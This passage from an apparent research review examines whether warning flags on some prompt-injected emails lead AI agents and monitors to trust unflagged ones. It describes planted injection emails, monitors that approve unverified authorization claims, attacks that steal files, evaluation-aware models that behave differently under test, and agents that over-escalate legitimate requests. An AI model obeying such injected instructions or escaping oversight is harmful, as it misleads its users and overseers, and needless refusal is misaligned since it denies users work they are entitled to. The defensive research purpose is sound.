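- **Marked unverified:** "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- **Unmarked:** "this action is authorized"
- **Marked verified:** "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

A careful monitor would approve these actions only when the authorization was verified. The table shows approval rates for five of the eleven monitors, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the three models that Hu ran locally (Llama and the two Qwens), the rate is the average probability of answering "approve". For the other two, it is the share of sampled answers that approved the action.

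| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Unmarked | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The "unverified" mark made the first four monitors approve the actions less often, though it had only a partial effect on GPT-4o-mini. When the authorization had no mark, these monitors approved the actions almost exactly as often as when it was marked verified. Across all eleven monitors, approval rates for unmarked and verified claims never differed by more than 0.06.

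Six of the eleven models mostly ignored the mark, approving actions at rates between 0.65 and 1.00 when the claim was marked unverified. Qwen2.5-3B, the most extreme case, almost never approved an action when the note contained no claim, but almost always did when the note contained the word "authorized", even next to "unverified". Mistral-7B approved every action that came with a claim.

The other monitors' results closely resemble the human ones. Many participants in Pennycook and colleagues' sharing study took a missing stamp as approval, and Llama and Qwen2.5-14B also treated an unlabeled claim as if someone had confirmed it.

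But the monitors may not have inferred anything from the missing mark. The unmarked note states that the action is authorized, so a model that takes statements at face value would approve it, and adding "VERIFIED" would change little. Hu's monitors also received only one note at a time, so the unmarked condition corresponds to q₀, the rate at which an agent obeys email 4 when nothing is flagged, and no condition corresponds to q₁, the rate when email 2 has a warning.

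The results may even limit how large the effect could be. If an agent takes a missing flag to mean that an item passed a check, its trust should rise at most to the level it gives an item marked verified. Llama's trust was already within one percentage point of that level when nothing was flagged. Trust could rise further in an agent that starts out suspicious of unmarked text, as agents probably do if their developers have trained or instructed them to distrust every tool result.

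Another limitation is that all eleven models are much weaker than those behind today's leading agents. The nine that Hu ran locally have between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

### How much of the change came from the mark

Removing the mark in this experiment also removed the words "Planner-Agent asserts that", so the unmarked note lost its attribution as well as its warning. Hu tested several other wordings on three of the monitors, which helps to separate the two. (Qwen2.5-14B ran at lower numerical precision here, so its figures differ slightly from those above.)

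| Wording beside the claim | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Verified" | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| "Requester-reported" | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| "Unconfirmed" | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| "Unverified" | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Explicit warning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Attributing the claim to the requester lowered Llama's approval by 41 points, about three-quarters of the fall that "unverified" produced. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's by only 11 points out of a possible 82. The two models therefore reached similar results for different reasons, with Llama responding mostly to the named source and Qwen2.5-14B mostly to the statement that nobody had checked the claim. An explicit warning stopped all three models from approving, which fits the earlier finding that specific labels work best.

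Hu also tested requests from two existing safety benchmarks. In these tests, the note always began with the attribution "A supervisor reports", and only the mark changed. Across nine open models, removing "unverified" raised average approval of 754 harmful prompts from 0.23 to 0.30, and of 250 unsafe tool uses from 0.63 to 0.74. Marking the claim verified raised approval further, to 0.37 and 0.76. The increases are much smaller than those for the monitors that heeded the mark in the main experiment, partly because the averages include models that ignore marks, and because many of the harmful prompts were bad enough to refuse whatever the note claimed. Still, they show that removing the mark can raise approval when nothing else changes.

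The "unverified" mark also lowered Llama's approval of harmless requests, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. Across the 16 harmless requests Hu included, approval fell from 0.70 to 0.40. The mark made Llama more reluctant to approve anything, but no better at telling risky requests from safe ones.

Telling the monitors how to interpret the marks didn't reliably help. Hu gave six of the open models an explicit policy to count only verified authorization and to refuse or escalate anything merely asserted. For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, approval of unmarked claims fell to about the level for claims marked unverified. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gap between those two approval levels grew. Llama became much less likely to approve harmless requests, even when their authorization was marked verified. If agents behave similarly, developers can't assume that explaining what a missing flag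 means will correct how every model treats it.

### Flags that disappear along the way

A flag can also be lost after a detector applies it. Agents often compress what they have read into shorter notes, and Hu checked whether those notes kept the "unverified" status. Two strong models read 250 notes written by five compressors. Depending on the compressor, between 36% and 90% of the notes presented the authorization as fact, with no sign that it was unverified. Ordinary summaries did better, dropping the status entirely in 10% to 13% of cases.

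When flags get lost, a missing flag is weaker evidence that an email is safe. In the earlier example, 2% of emails are malicious and the detector has 90% recall. If half of all flags disappear before the agent uses its notes, the share of injections that still have a flag falls to 45%, and the chance that an unflagged email is malicious rises from 0.21% to 1.1%. An agent that knows its detector's recall but not how often its notes lose flags would underestimate this risk about fivefold.

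### When the text makes no claim

Language models don't always read a missing label as approval. In *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration*, Mahapatra (2026) gave agents a customer record and let them decide whether to message an outside agent. The record began with "CONFIDENTIAL - INTERNAL ONLY", with "PUBLIC - OK TO SHARE", or with no label. Everything else of substance was identical. The table shows how many runs produced a message containing at least one of six private details word for word.

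| Model | Confidential | No label | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Here the models treated an unlabeled record much more like a confidential one than a public one. Claude in particular sent nothing without permission. The agents' instructions prohibited sending sensitive content without authorization, and the records contained login credentials and internal notes, so caution was the natural default. The experiment can't show whether the confidential label had any effect, because the models disclosed so little without it. The experiment also used only ten different records, each four times per label.

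The two sets of results are compatible. Without a label, the models probably relied on the text and their instructions. Hu's notes described the action to the monitor as authorized, while Mahapatra's records gave the agent reasons to hold back. The attack in email 4 combines the two situations because it claims that the reader's assistant has full authorization but arrives in a tool result, which a well-instructed agent treats with suspicion. A missing flag might therefore matter most when the agent is already undecided.

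### Failed checks matter more than passed ones

A missing flag is a weak, implicit form of "this passed the check". *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) measured the effect of an explicit pass. Ten models were asked to negotiate the sale of an invention and decide how much of it to reveal to the buyer. Revealing details would be safe inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that outsiders can't read. The prompt told the model whether it was in one. In two versions, the model also had to run a security check, which always passed in one version and always failed in the other. Another model scored each reply from 0 (nothing revealed) to 1 (everything revealed).

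| What the prompt told the model | Security check | Average disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Not in a protected environment | None | 0.303 |
| In a protected environment | None | 0.445 |
| In a protected environment | Passed | 0.468 |
| In a protected environment | Failed | 0.091 |

Compared with no check, a passed check raised average disclosure by 0.023 and a failed check lowered it by 0.354, about fifteen times as much. After a failed check, all ten models revealed less than when the prompt stated explicitly that they had no protection.

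As in Hu's main experiment, models on average treated an unchecked assurance almost like a checked one. But individual models differed widely. After a check passed, disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fell from 0.75 to 0.22 for GPT-4o. Seven models revealed more and three revealed less, and the typical change in either direction was about 0.23. It's strange that a successful check would make a model more guarded. GPT-4o's median reply after a pass revealed nothing, so the requirement to run a check may have affected it more than the result did.

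These differences could matter a lot for partial flagging. If a missing flag raised trust as much as an explicit pass does here, the break-even recall, below which flags do more harm than good, would be about 6% with the pooled figures and about 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Most detectors would easily exceed 6%. In practice, a missing flag would probably raise trust less than this. Neither number is an estimate for agents, because revealing an invention isn't the same as obeying an injection. But a test on one model could clearly give the wrong answer about another.

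### Treating an incomplete list as complete

The implied truth effect can arise by inference only if a model reasons from "no warning here" to "no problem here". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reasoning directly. One question asked whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title, and the model saw a list of titles without that phrase. The right answer was no if the list was the official index of the whole conference, but if it was only the top 20 results of a keyword search, the right answer was that nobody could tell.

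With a simple prompt, the models often answered "no" when the evidence left the question open. The error rate in such cases was 37% for Qwen3.5-9B, 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 76% for Gemma-4-12B. They did worst when they had to work out from the type of source that a list was incomplete. Across the main prompts, they recognized this at most 28% of the time, but they were right at least 82% of the time when the source implied a complete list.

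Explaining the task and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped greatly when the text explicitly said how complete the list was. The models then got both versions of a question right in 95% to 100% of cases, but in only 6% to 15% when they had to infer the list's completeness from its source.

The flag on email 2 works like an incomplete list of suspicious emails. The agent can see one entry but usually isn't told how many attacks the detector misses. Models that reasoned as these three did would tend to conclude that email 4 was safe. These results are the best evidence that models make the mistake behind over-trust, rather than just believing what they read. The main weakness is that Min and colleagues asked outright about the missing item, while an agent summarizing an inbox might never consider whether email 4 is on the detector's list.

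### Four predictions for email 4

Suppose again that a detector flags email 2 and misses the attack in email 4. The agent might infer that email 4 passed the check. Email 4 might also seem safer by contrast with the flagged message. Alternatively, the flag might make the agent more suspicious of the whole inbox, or it might change only how the agent treats email 2.

There is decent evidence that labeling some inputs as suspicious does not make models trust the unlabeled ones more. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at noticing what someone has removed from a text. Attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier parts of its input, may work poorly on gaps because a gap contains nothing to attend to. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved results substantially. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that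 check AI-written medical notes. A second round of checking upheld 32% of the wrong doses these models reported, but only 6% of the omissions.

A model can take email 4 as approved without noticing that it has no flag. The warning on email 2 is in the text, and from it the model can work out that a detector is running and infer that unflagged emails passed. Writing "no threat found" next to email 4 would make that inference even easier, so an explicit pass may be riskier than no label.

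Labels sometimes have too little effect on the labeled item for much to spill over to unlabeled items. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, added a statement to an agent's context and changed only whether a marker described its source as trusted or untrusted. The marker changed the agent's action in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the right action, and in 1.7% when it supported the right action. In people, the spillover from fact-check warnings was roughly a third to a half as large as the warning effect. At the same ratio, spillover here would change fewer than 3% of actions. However, every task also contained trusted evidence that pointed to the right action, so the marker had little chance to change the agent's choice. The study also tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and some newer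 models almost always follow labels on their memories.

Models may also be less easily swayed by labels than people. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of online comments, some of which contained fallacies. People rated the flawed comments about 3.4 out of 5 when a label attributed them to a human, and 2.4 when there was no label. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar ratings whatever the label, so the headline results may not carry over to models. But the labels described who wrote a comment, not whether it was suspicious, and the models rated each comment separately.

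The main evidence for general vigilance is that failed security checks made all ten models more guarded than a plain statement that they had no protection. Han reports that in the experiments with labels on tools, labeling led the agent to distrust both tools when two were available together. This is what vigilance predicts if only one tool was labeled, but it isn't spillover if both were. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) also suggests that labels can make a model more cautious in general. When messages included information about where they came from, the model Nemotron stopped acting on false claims, which it had done half the time when messages were unsigned, but it also acted on true claims 57 percentage points less often. The information didn't change how often Claude and Llama acted on false claims.

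A failed security check is a warning about everything the model does in that environment, though, so it makes sense to be more careful everywhere. A flag on email 2 is a narrower warning. It gives the agent some reason to suspect the other four emails, but the agent could reasonably decide that the problem is confined to the flagged one.

Contrast seems most likely when an agent has to choose between items. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. When one table named a source and the other had the note "No source available", every model shifted toward the table with a source, even if the source was an invented social media user. A label on one item can therefore lower a model's reliance on another, and a warning on one item could presumably raise it. But in the main tests the models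 had to pick one of two answers, so any gain for one table was a loss for the other. This resembles a choice between two emails that give different bank details for the same supplier more than it resembles the case of email 4, which doesn't compete with email 2. The table without a source also had an explicit note, not just a missing label.

Contrast can also occur when items don't compete. *AMEL* (2026) examines how earlier verdicts in a conversation affect a model's later ones. The model moved toward the earlier verdicts when they matched the correct answer for the next item, and away from them when they didn't. An agent that thinks email 4 is ordinary office business might therefore become surer of this after seeing a warning on something quite different. The shifts were larger when the model was less certain, which again suggests that the effect would be largest for an attack the agent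 is undecided about. But a single flag is a much weaker influence than a series of verdicts.

Reading a missing label as approval has the best support as a way of reasoning, but the evidence that agents do it is only indirect. Hu's monitors treated unmarked claims like verified ones, and the models that Min and colleagues tested often mistook incomplete lists for complete ones. To over-trust unlabeled emails for this reason, an agent would still have to heed the flag, realize that a detector had scanned the other emails, and overestimate how much the detector catches.

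For models that mostly ignore labels, the safest prediction is no spillover. For models that heed them, vigilance seems somewhat more likely than over-trust, because the flag on email 2 is an explicit alarm, while its reassurance about email 4 is only implied. In the security-check study, an alarm moved every model in the same direction, but reassurance did not. This judgment is tentative, and the prompt could easily change the balance. An agent told that a detector scans every email has more reason to trust an unflagged one than an agent that only sees a warning. Both effects could also occur together and partly cancel out, as they seem to have done in one of the AI-image label studies.

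## What experiment would measure the effect in an agent?

Researchers could measure the effect by giving an agent the same five emails many times, changing only the labels around email 4, and counting how often the agent obeys the instructions in email 4. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so this section describes a design and uses hypothetical results in its worked examples. Detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 30% to 35% would take about 1,370 runs per labeling scheme, which is feasible. It is harder to show that the extra trust is excessive, because the absence of a flag justifies some of it.

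### Five versions of one inbox

The user asks for a summary of the unread emails, and the agent fetches all five with one tool call. Email 4 always contains the same planted request for an employee's name and address and is never labeled.

| Version | Email 2 | Emails 1 and 3 | Emails 4 and 5 | Statement in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | no label | no label | no label | none |
| Flag | warning | no label | no label | none |
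| Neutral label | notice of equal length | no label | no label | none |
| Flag and verification labels | warning | "Checked" | no label | none |
| Flag and "not checked" | warning | no label | no label | "The scanner did not check the emails that have no label." |

The implied truth effect is q₁ − q₀, the attack success rate for email 4 in the flag version minus the rate in the version with no labels. A negative result would mean the flag made the attack in email 4 less likely to succeed.

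Fetching the emails together ensures that the agent receives email 4. In the tests by Mavali and colleagues, agents never came across the planted text in 10% to 22% of runs, depending on the model. If labels changed which emails an agent opened, they could change the attack success rate without changing how much the agent trusted what it read.

The order of the emails should vary, but in the same way for every version. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) reports that putting an outdated note first made a very small model rely on it more and two larger models rely on it less. The layout of the prompt matters too. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved the list of available tools from the system prompt to after the newest tool result, and the attack success rate on simulated banking tasks fell from 48% to 29%.

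If the agent often obeys email 2 when it has no flag, it will already have forwarded confidential mail in many of the runs without labels, and that could affect what it does about email 4. The simplest remedy is to make the attack in email 2 so crude that the agent almost never obeys it. Separate runs with a stronger attack in email 2 can then show whether the flag makes the agent less likely to obey. If it doesn't, finding no effect on email 4 would be weak evidence about agents that do respond to flags.

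### What the other versions rule out

A flag makes the prompt longer and draws attention to email 2, perhaps away from email 4. Either could change the agent's behavior even if the agent infers nothing about a detector. The neutral version, based on Han's placebo label, replaces "Warning: this email may contain instructions from an attacker" with "Notice: this email may contain questions from a supplier", which is the same number of words but suggests no danger. If the notice raises the success rate of email 4 as much as the warning does, suspicion isn't the cause. The control is imperfect because a warning probably attracts more attention than a notice.

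Comparing the flag with the neutral label also avoids most of a less obvious bias, which can arise if the researchers polish email 4 until it works well on an agent that sees no labels. The wording may then be fragile, so that any change elsewhere in the prompt weakens it. That would lower q₁ and could hide an implied truth effect. The comparison helps because both labels change the prompt.

General caution could also hide the effect. Wang and colleagues cite studies in which misinformation labels also reduced people's trust in unrelated information. The "not checked" version keeps the alarm about email 2 but removes the reason to think that email 4 passed a scan. Suppose email 4 succeeds in 30% of runs with no labels, 30% with a flag, and 24% with a flag and the "not checked" statement. The flag seems to have no effect, but it may have lowered the rate by 6 points through caution and raised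 it by 6 through reassurance. Both figures could be too high, because the statement also acts as a warning. A sixth version, with the statement but no flag, would show how much caution the statement causes by itself.

Models may also misread the statement, as some of Hu's monitors did when given an explicit policy about verification. The version with verification labels conveys the same information without a statement, since email 4 would say "Checked" if it had passed. If the implied truth effect disappears in both versions, inference from the missing flag is the likely cause. If the effect persists in both, contrast with the flagged email becomes a more plausible cause, though the model may have failed to notice that nobody had checked email 4.

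### Separating over-trust from justified trust

To find out how much trust is justified, the researchers can simulate the detector. They generate many inboxes in which each email independently has a 20% chance of containing an injection, so an attack in one email is no evidence of an attack in another. This keeps the correct answer simple. They then flag injections at a chosen rate, the detector's recall. In the prompt, they tell the agent the 20% figure and give the recall as 90% in some runs and 10% in others. They also set the actual recall to 90% or 10%, regardless of the figure in the prompt.

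In a separate copy of each run, the researchers stop the agent once it has read the emails and ask how likely email 4 is to contain an injection. (Asking during the main run could put the agent on guard.) The text of email 4 is evidence too, so the right answer isn't simply the probability that follows from the base rate and the missing flag. But the missing flag should still multiply the odds by the factor given earlier, (1 − cr) / (1 − cf). If a model answers 20% when no detector is running, and the detector scans everything with a false-positive rate of 1%, the correct answers are:

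| Recall | Correct answer when email 4 has no flag |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 11.2% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| Email 4 not checked | 20% |

A model that answers 5% regardless of the detector's recall overestimates the chance that email 4 is an attack when recall is 90% and greatly underestimates it when recall is 10%. The calculation should use the detector's recall on attacks like email 4, not its overall recall.

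The researchers should compare the model's answer with two correct answers, one for the detector's stated recall and one for its actual recall. The first comparison tests the model's reasoning, and the second shows how exposed the user is. A model can't discover the actual recall from a single inbox. To test whether it would correct a false claim about the detector, the researchers could include in the prompt a record of earlier inboxes that shows which attacks the detector missed.

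A model's answers about email 4 may not match its actions. The "not checked" version tests behavior directly, without needing probabilities. In that version, a missing flag gives no evidence about the email, so if the agent obeys email 4 more often than it does with no labels, the excess is over-trust.

### A false claim as the target

Some models resist planted instructions but may still accept an email's factual claims. In a second set of runs, email 4 could therefore contain no instruction and only state that the new employee starts on the 9th, when the user's calendar lists the 2nd. The attack succeeds if the summary gives the 9th without mentioning the conflict.

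This target also makes over-trust easier to identify, because a missing flag gives the agent almost no reason to believe the date more. A clean scan slightly lowers the chance that the sender is malicious, so it might justify a small increase in belief, but a large one would be hard to defend.

The researchers would need to check that each planted claim is false and that it reached the agent. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes an audit of 3,319 errors that a program had planted in tool results. In 204 cases the program had changed the first number it found instead of the intended one, and 20 of those changes, such as turning 0 into −0, made no difference.

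### How many runs it would take

For independent runs, the usual approximation for the number needed in each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₀(1 − q₀) + q₁(1 − q₁)] / (q₁ − q₀)²

where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

| Rate with no labels | Rate with a flag | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | about 350 |
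| 30% | 35% | about 1,370 |
| 30% | 31% | about 33,000 |
| 2% | 3% | about 3,800 |

All five versions would take about 6,900 runs at the second row's size. A rise of one point, similar to the effect of "disputed" tags on people's accuracy ratings, would take a very large number of runs to detect. The researchers should also name q₁ − q₀ as the main comparison in advance, because five versions allow ten pairwise comparisons and one could easily look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) describes software that calculates sample sizes in this way and corrects for multiple comparisons.

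The formula assumes that every run is independent, but repeated runs of one inbox are not. Jia and colleagues replayed tasks from AgentDojo, the simulated workplace benchmark, up to the point where an agent read an injection, and then reran the rest several times. For the model Qwen3-8B, differences between situations accounted for 91% of the variance in outcomes when the model answered without reasoning first, and 62% when it reasoned. With m runs per inbox and a share ρ of the variance between inboxes, the number of runs needed for a given precision grows by a factor of

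1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the researchers run each of 137 inboxes ten times, the 1,370 runs give only as much information as about 150 independent runs when the agent doesn't use reasoning, or 210 when it does.

Using the same inboxes in every version recovers much of the loss, because an inbox that nearly always fools the agent will do so with or without a flag. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for such paired comparisons:

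n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₀²/K + σ₁²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of inboxes, K is the number of runs per inbox in each version, and δ is the difference to detect. The flag's effect varies between inboxes with variance ω², and outcomes vary between runs of the same inbox with variances σ₀² and σ₁². Assuming the 62% figure, a rise from 30% to 35%, and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in the flag's effect between inboxes (a guess), the test needs about 590 inboxes with one run each per version, or about 120 with ten runs each. The second option requires writing about a fifth as many versions of email 4 but takes twice as many runs.

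Changing the names and dates in an email doesn't make it a new email for this purpose. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied math problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. A small pilot predicted this loss of precision closely, so a pilot would be a sensible way to estimate ω² instead of guessing it.

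Jia and colleagues' results are also a good reason to run each inbox more than once if the budget allows. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered the attack success rate by 4.6 points, but 14% of comparisons based on single runs showed an increase. For the final analysis, *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, suggests mixed models, a type of regression that separates variation between test items from variation between repeated runs of the same item. It also distinguishes performance on a fixed set of items from performance on the wider population they represent. Performance on the wider population matters more here because attackers will write new emails.

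### Low baselines and models that notice tests

Many current models rarely obey injections. In Motwani's memory tests, labels left the attack success rate near zero for four of the six models. If the injection in email 4 never works, more runs won't reveal a small change in trust, and added caution can't lower the success rate any further.

Testing with harmless requests can give a higher baseline. GPT-5.5 usually followed the unrelated instructions in the tests by Mavali and colleagues, so its compliance rate had plenty of room to rise or fall. But Sonnet treated untrusted notes quite differently when money was at stake, so a result for harmless requests might not carry over to payments. It would be best to test both, with attacks strong enough to succeed sometimes.

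Models may also behave better because they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. If this awareness were equally common in every version of the experiment, it would mostly lower the baseline. The problem would be worse if the flag itself made the model suspect a test, because the effect could look like general caution. The researchers could count how often the model mentions a test in each version, as *Propensity Inference* (2026) did for other changes to a model's surroundings. But this works only for models whose reasoning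 they can read, and a model may not mention its suspicion.

The prompt should never mention the implied truth effect, which is probably in the models' training data. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) repeated a famous conformity experiment in which the other participants all give the same wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. The rate fell to 39% when Bose replaced the textbook task with invented material. Two Llama models hardly conformed in any of these conditions. Newly written emails are therefore safer to use than adapted headlines, which a model might recognize.

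### Which benchmarks could host the test

AgentDojo is the best starting point. It places attacks inside realistic content, such as the body of an email, and checks whether the agent actually sent a message or moved money (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 pairs of user tasks and attacks, 560 of them in the simulated office. But these pairs reuse only 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, according to *The Agent Knew* (2026), so the benchmark has far fewer than 949 independent cases. It also has usable baselines for some models. When the models were told not to obey instructions in tool results, 26% of attacks still succeeded against gpt-oss and 7.7% against Gemma-4.

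AgentDojo would need several changes. Each test has one attack goal, so researchers would have to add a second attack for the detector to flag. According to *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), the benchmark's attack templates also wrap the planted text in "INFORMATION" tags. Researchers would have to remove these tags because they conspicuously mark the target that is supposed to be unlabeled. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that some attacks overwrite information the agent needs. In one case, the attack replaces the contents of a bill the user has asked the agent to pay. This would distort the share of user tasks that agents complete. Dhouib and colleagues argue that researchers should always report that share beside attack success, because an agent that gives up early looks secure.

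The benchmark of harmless side instructions by Mavali and colleagues avoids the problem of low baselines and records whether the agent saw the planted text. But it puts the helpful detail and the unrelated instruction in the same place, so experimenters would have to add separate files to flag. Emails that succeeded as attacks in the LLMail-Inject contest would be more realistic targets than the templates in either benchmark, though experimenters would also have to build an inbox around them.

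In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used longer tasks, with 40 command-line jobs and 56 attacks, but ran each combination only once per model. They also replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22% worked again. Part of that drop is probably chance, because some of those attacks would have failed on a second try even in the original setup. But the software around a model can evidently change the results a lot, so a test of Claude Code's warnings should run in Claude Code with the warnings that auto mode really uses.

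## Which labeling designs keep silence from being read as approval?

The most reliable design has the system, rather than the model, decide which actions untrusted text can trigger. An email then can't trigger more actions just because it has no flag, but the agent may complete far fewer tasks. When mistakes do little harm, marking all untrusted text and silently removing what the detector catches is probably better than showing flags on a few items, unless the detector is good. No published study compares these designs by measuring how an agent treats an unflagged email beside a flagged one, so the case for each relies on related experiments and some arithmetic.

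The table shows how five designs would present three of the emails. As before, the detector catches email 2, misses the attack in email 4 and can't read email 5.

| Design | Email 2 | Email 4 | Email 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label checked emails too | "Possible injection" | "Checked" | no label |
| Mark everything, add flags | "Untrusted" and "Possible injection" | "Untrusted" | "Untrusted" |
| Explain missing flags in the prompt | "Possible injection" | no label | no label |
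| Remove suspicious text | removed | no label | no label |
| Enforce trust outside the model | restricted, whatever its label | restricted, whatever its label | restricted, whatever its label |

### Labeling the emails that passed

If every email that passes the scan is labeled "Checked", a missing label means that nobody has vouched for the email. "TRUE" stamps on headlines removed the implied truth effect among readers in this way. The labels also let the agent tell scanned emails from unscanned ones. In the earlier example of a detector that could read only half of the emails, an unflagged email had a 1.1% chance of being malicious. With "Checked" labels, the agent can tell whether an unflagged email passed the scan, which puts the chance at 0.21%, or was never scanned, which puts it at 2%.

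Email 4 is an attack that the detector scanned and missed, so its "Checked" label wrongly suggests that it is safe. If recall on attacks of this kind is really 10%, a "Checked" email has a 1.8% chance of being malicious, almost the same as an unscanned one.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of mistaken labels in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They altered search results so that, for example, a former German chancellor appeared to be the current one, and then labeled the results' reliability "High" or "Low". Six models repeated the false answer 74.9% of the time with "High", 70.3% with "Low" and 75.4% with no label. The wrong "High" label did little extra damage on average, mainly because the models already accepted most of the false results without it. The comparison with no label is also slightly unfair, because the models were told to consider labels only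 in the labeled runs. A mistaken "Checked" label could do more harm to an agent that starts out suspicious, because its trust has more room to rise.

More exact wording might help. "Scanned for hidden instructions, none found" is a narrower claim than "Checked". A system could also label email 5 "Not scanned" and leave the emails that passed unlabeled. That would fix the confusion about email 5 without labeling email 4 as safe, but the missing label on email 4 would then mean that it had passed, so the agent could still trust it too much.

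### Marking everything and adding flags

Channel marking keeps email 4 from looking like the user's own words. It can be very effective if the mark is emphatic. In *The Envelope Layer*, Han (2026) had one agent ask another to install a tool that would steal a sensitive file. The weak label only identified the message as coming through a channel between agents. The strong label identified the sender and marked the message as untrusted, and the system prompt explained the label. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, the model at least partly went along with the attack in 84% of runs without a label, 69% with the weak label and 28% with the strong one. In Claude Code, the shares were 74%, 42% and 13%.

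Han's attackers didn't adapt to the label. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which a program rewrote each attack for up to twelve rounds. They tried several defenses on DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a personal assistant, a customer-service agent and a command-line agent. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the agent's task score without attacks.

| Defense | Personal assistant | Customer service | Command line |
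|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% / 82.5% | 45.9% / 96.0% | 44.4% / 82.2% |
| Spotlighting: marks every tool result | 25.0% / 80.4% | 20.0% / 92.6% | 37.8% / 77.8% |
| PromptArmor: deletes suspicious passages | 35.4% / 78.0% | 43.5% / 90.5% | 35.6% / 82.2% |
| DataSentinel: replaces suspicious results with a notice | 41.7% / 77.1% | 43.5% / 92.5% | 28.9% / 73.3% |
| CaMeL: separates planning from reading | 0% / 33.7% | not tested | 0% / 0% |

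Spotlighting cut attack success by about half in two settings and lowered the task score by only a few points, a much better result than in the *RAISED* tests. Each setting had fewer than 90 attacks, so small differences in the table mean little. None of these defenses leaves a warning beside suspicious text, so the results don't show what adding a warning to the marks would do.

In the combined design, an agent could still come to trust unflagged emails more, because email 2 carries a warning that email 4 lacks. The flags would then undo part of the marks' benefit, much as headline tags seemed to cancel the doubt raised by a general warning in Clayton and colleagues' study.

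Flags also add less when marks work well. Suppose marking every email cuts an attack's success rate from 30% to 15%. A flag can then lower it by at most another 15 points. If the flag on email 2 also cancels the effect of the mark on email 4, email 4's success rate goes back up by 15 points, and flags increase the total number of successful attacks unless recall is above 50%. A developer who wants both marks and flags could repeat the general rule in the flag, for instance by adding that the other emails remain untrusted. Nobody seems to have tested whether that works.

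### Explaining what a missing flag means

The easiest remedy is to state in the prompt that the scanner misses some attacks and can't read some files, so text without a warning is still untrusted. But Hu's monitors responded unevenly to a similar policy, and one of them approved legitimate requests much less often.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) shows that a strong instruction can make agents far too cautious. An agent had to decide whether to grant access to files, and its only evidence was a stored note about the requester's clearance. An instruction not to trust the note stopped every wrong grant in all five models when the note was wrong, but it also made all five escalate every request to a human when the note was correct. A passive "unverified" tag was also unreliable. With a correct note, it caused one model to escalate 74% of requests and another to escalate none.

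The agent did much better when it could check another source. Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory that listed the true clearance, and they refused the improper requests and granted the proper ones without asking anyone. They used the directory sensibly even without the instruction to distrust the note. The directory was always right, but an attacker might be able to change that. Still, the result suggests that the sentence about missing flags should also include instructions for checking. For email 4, the agent could ask the user whether the compliance request is real.

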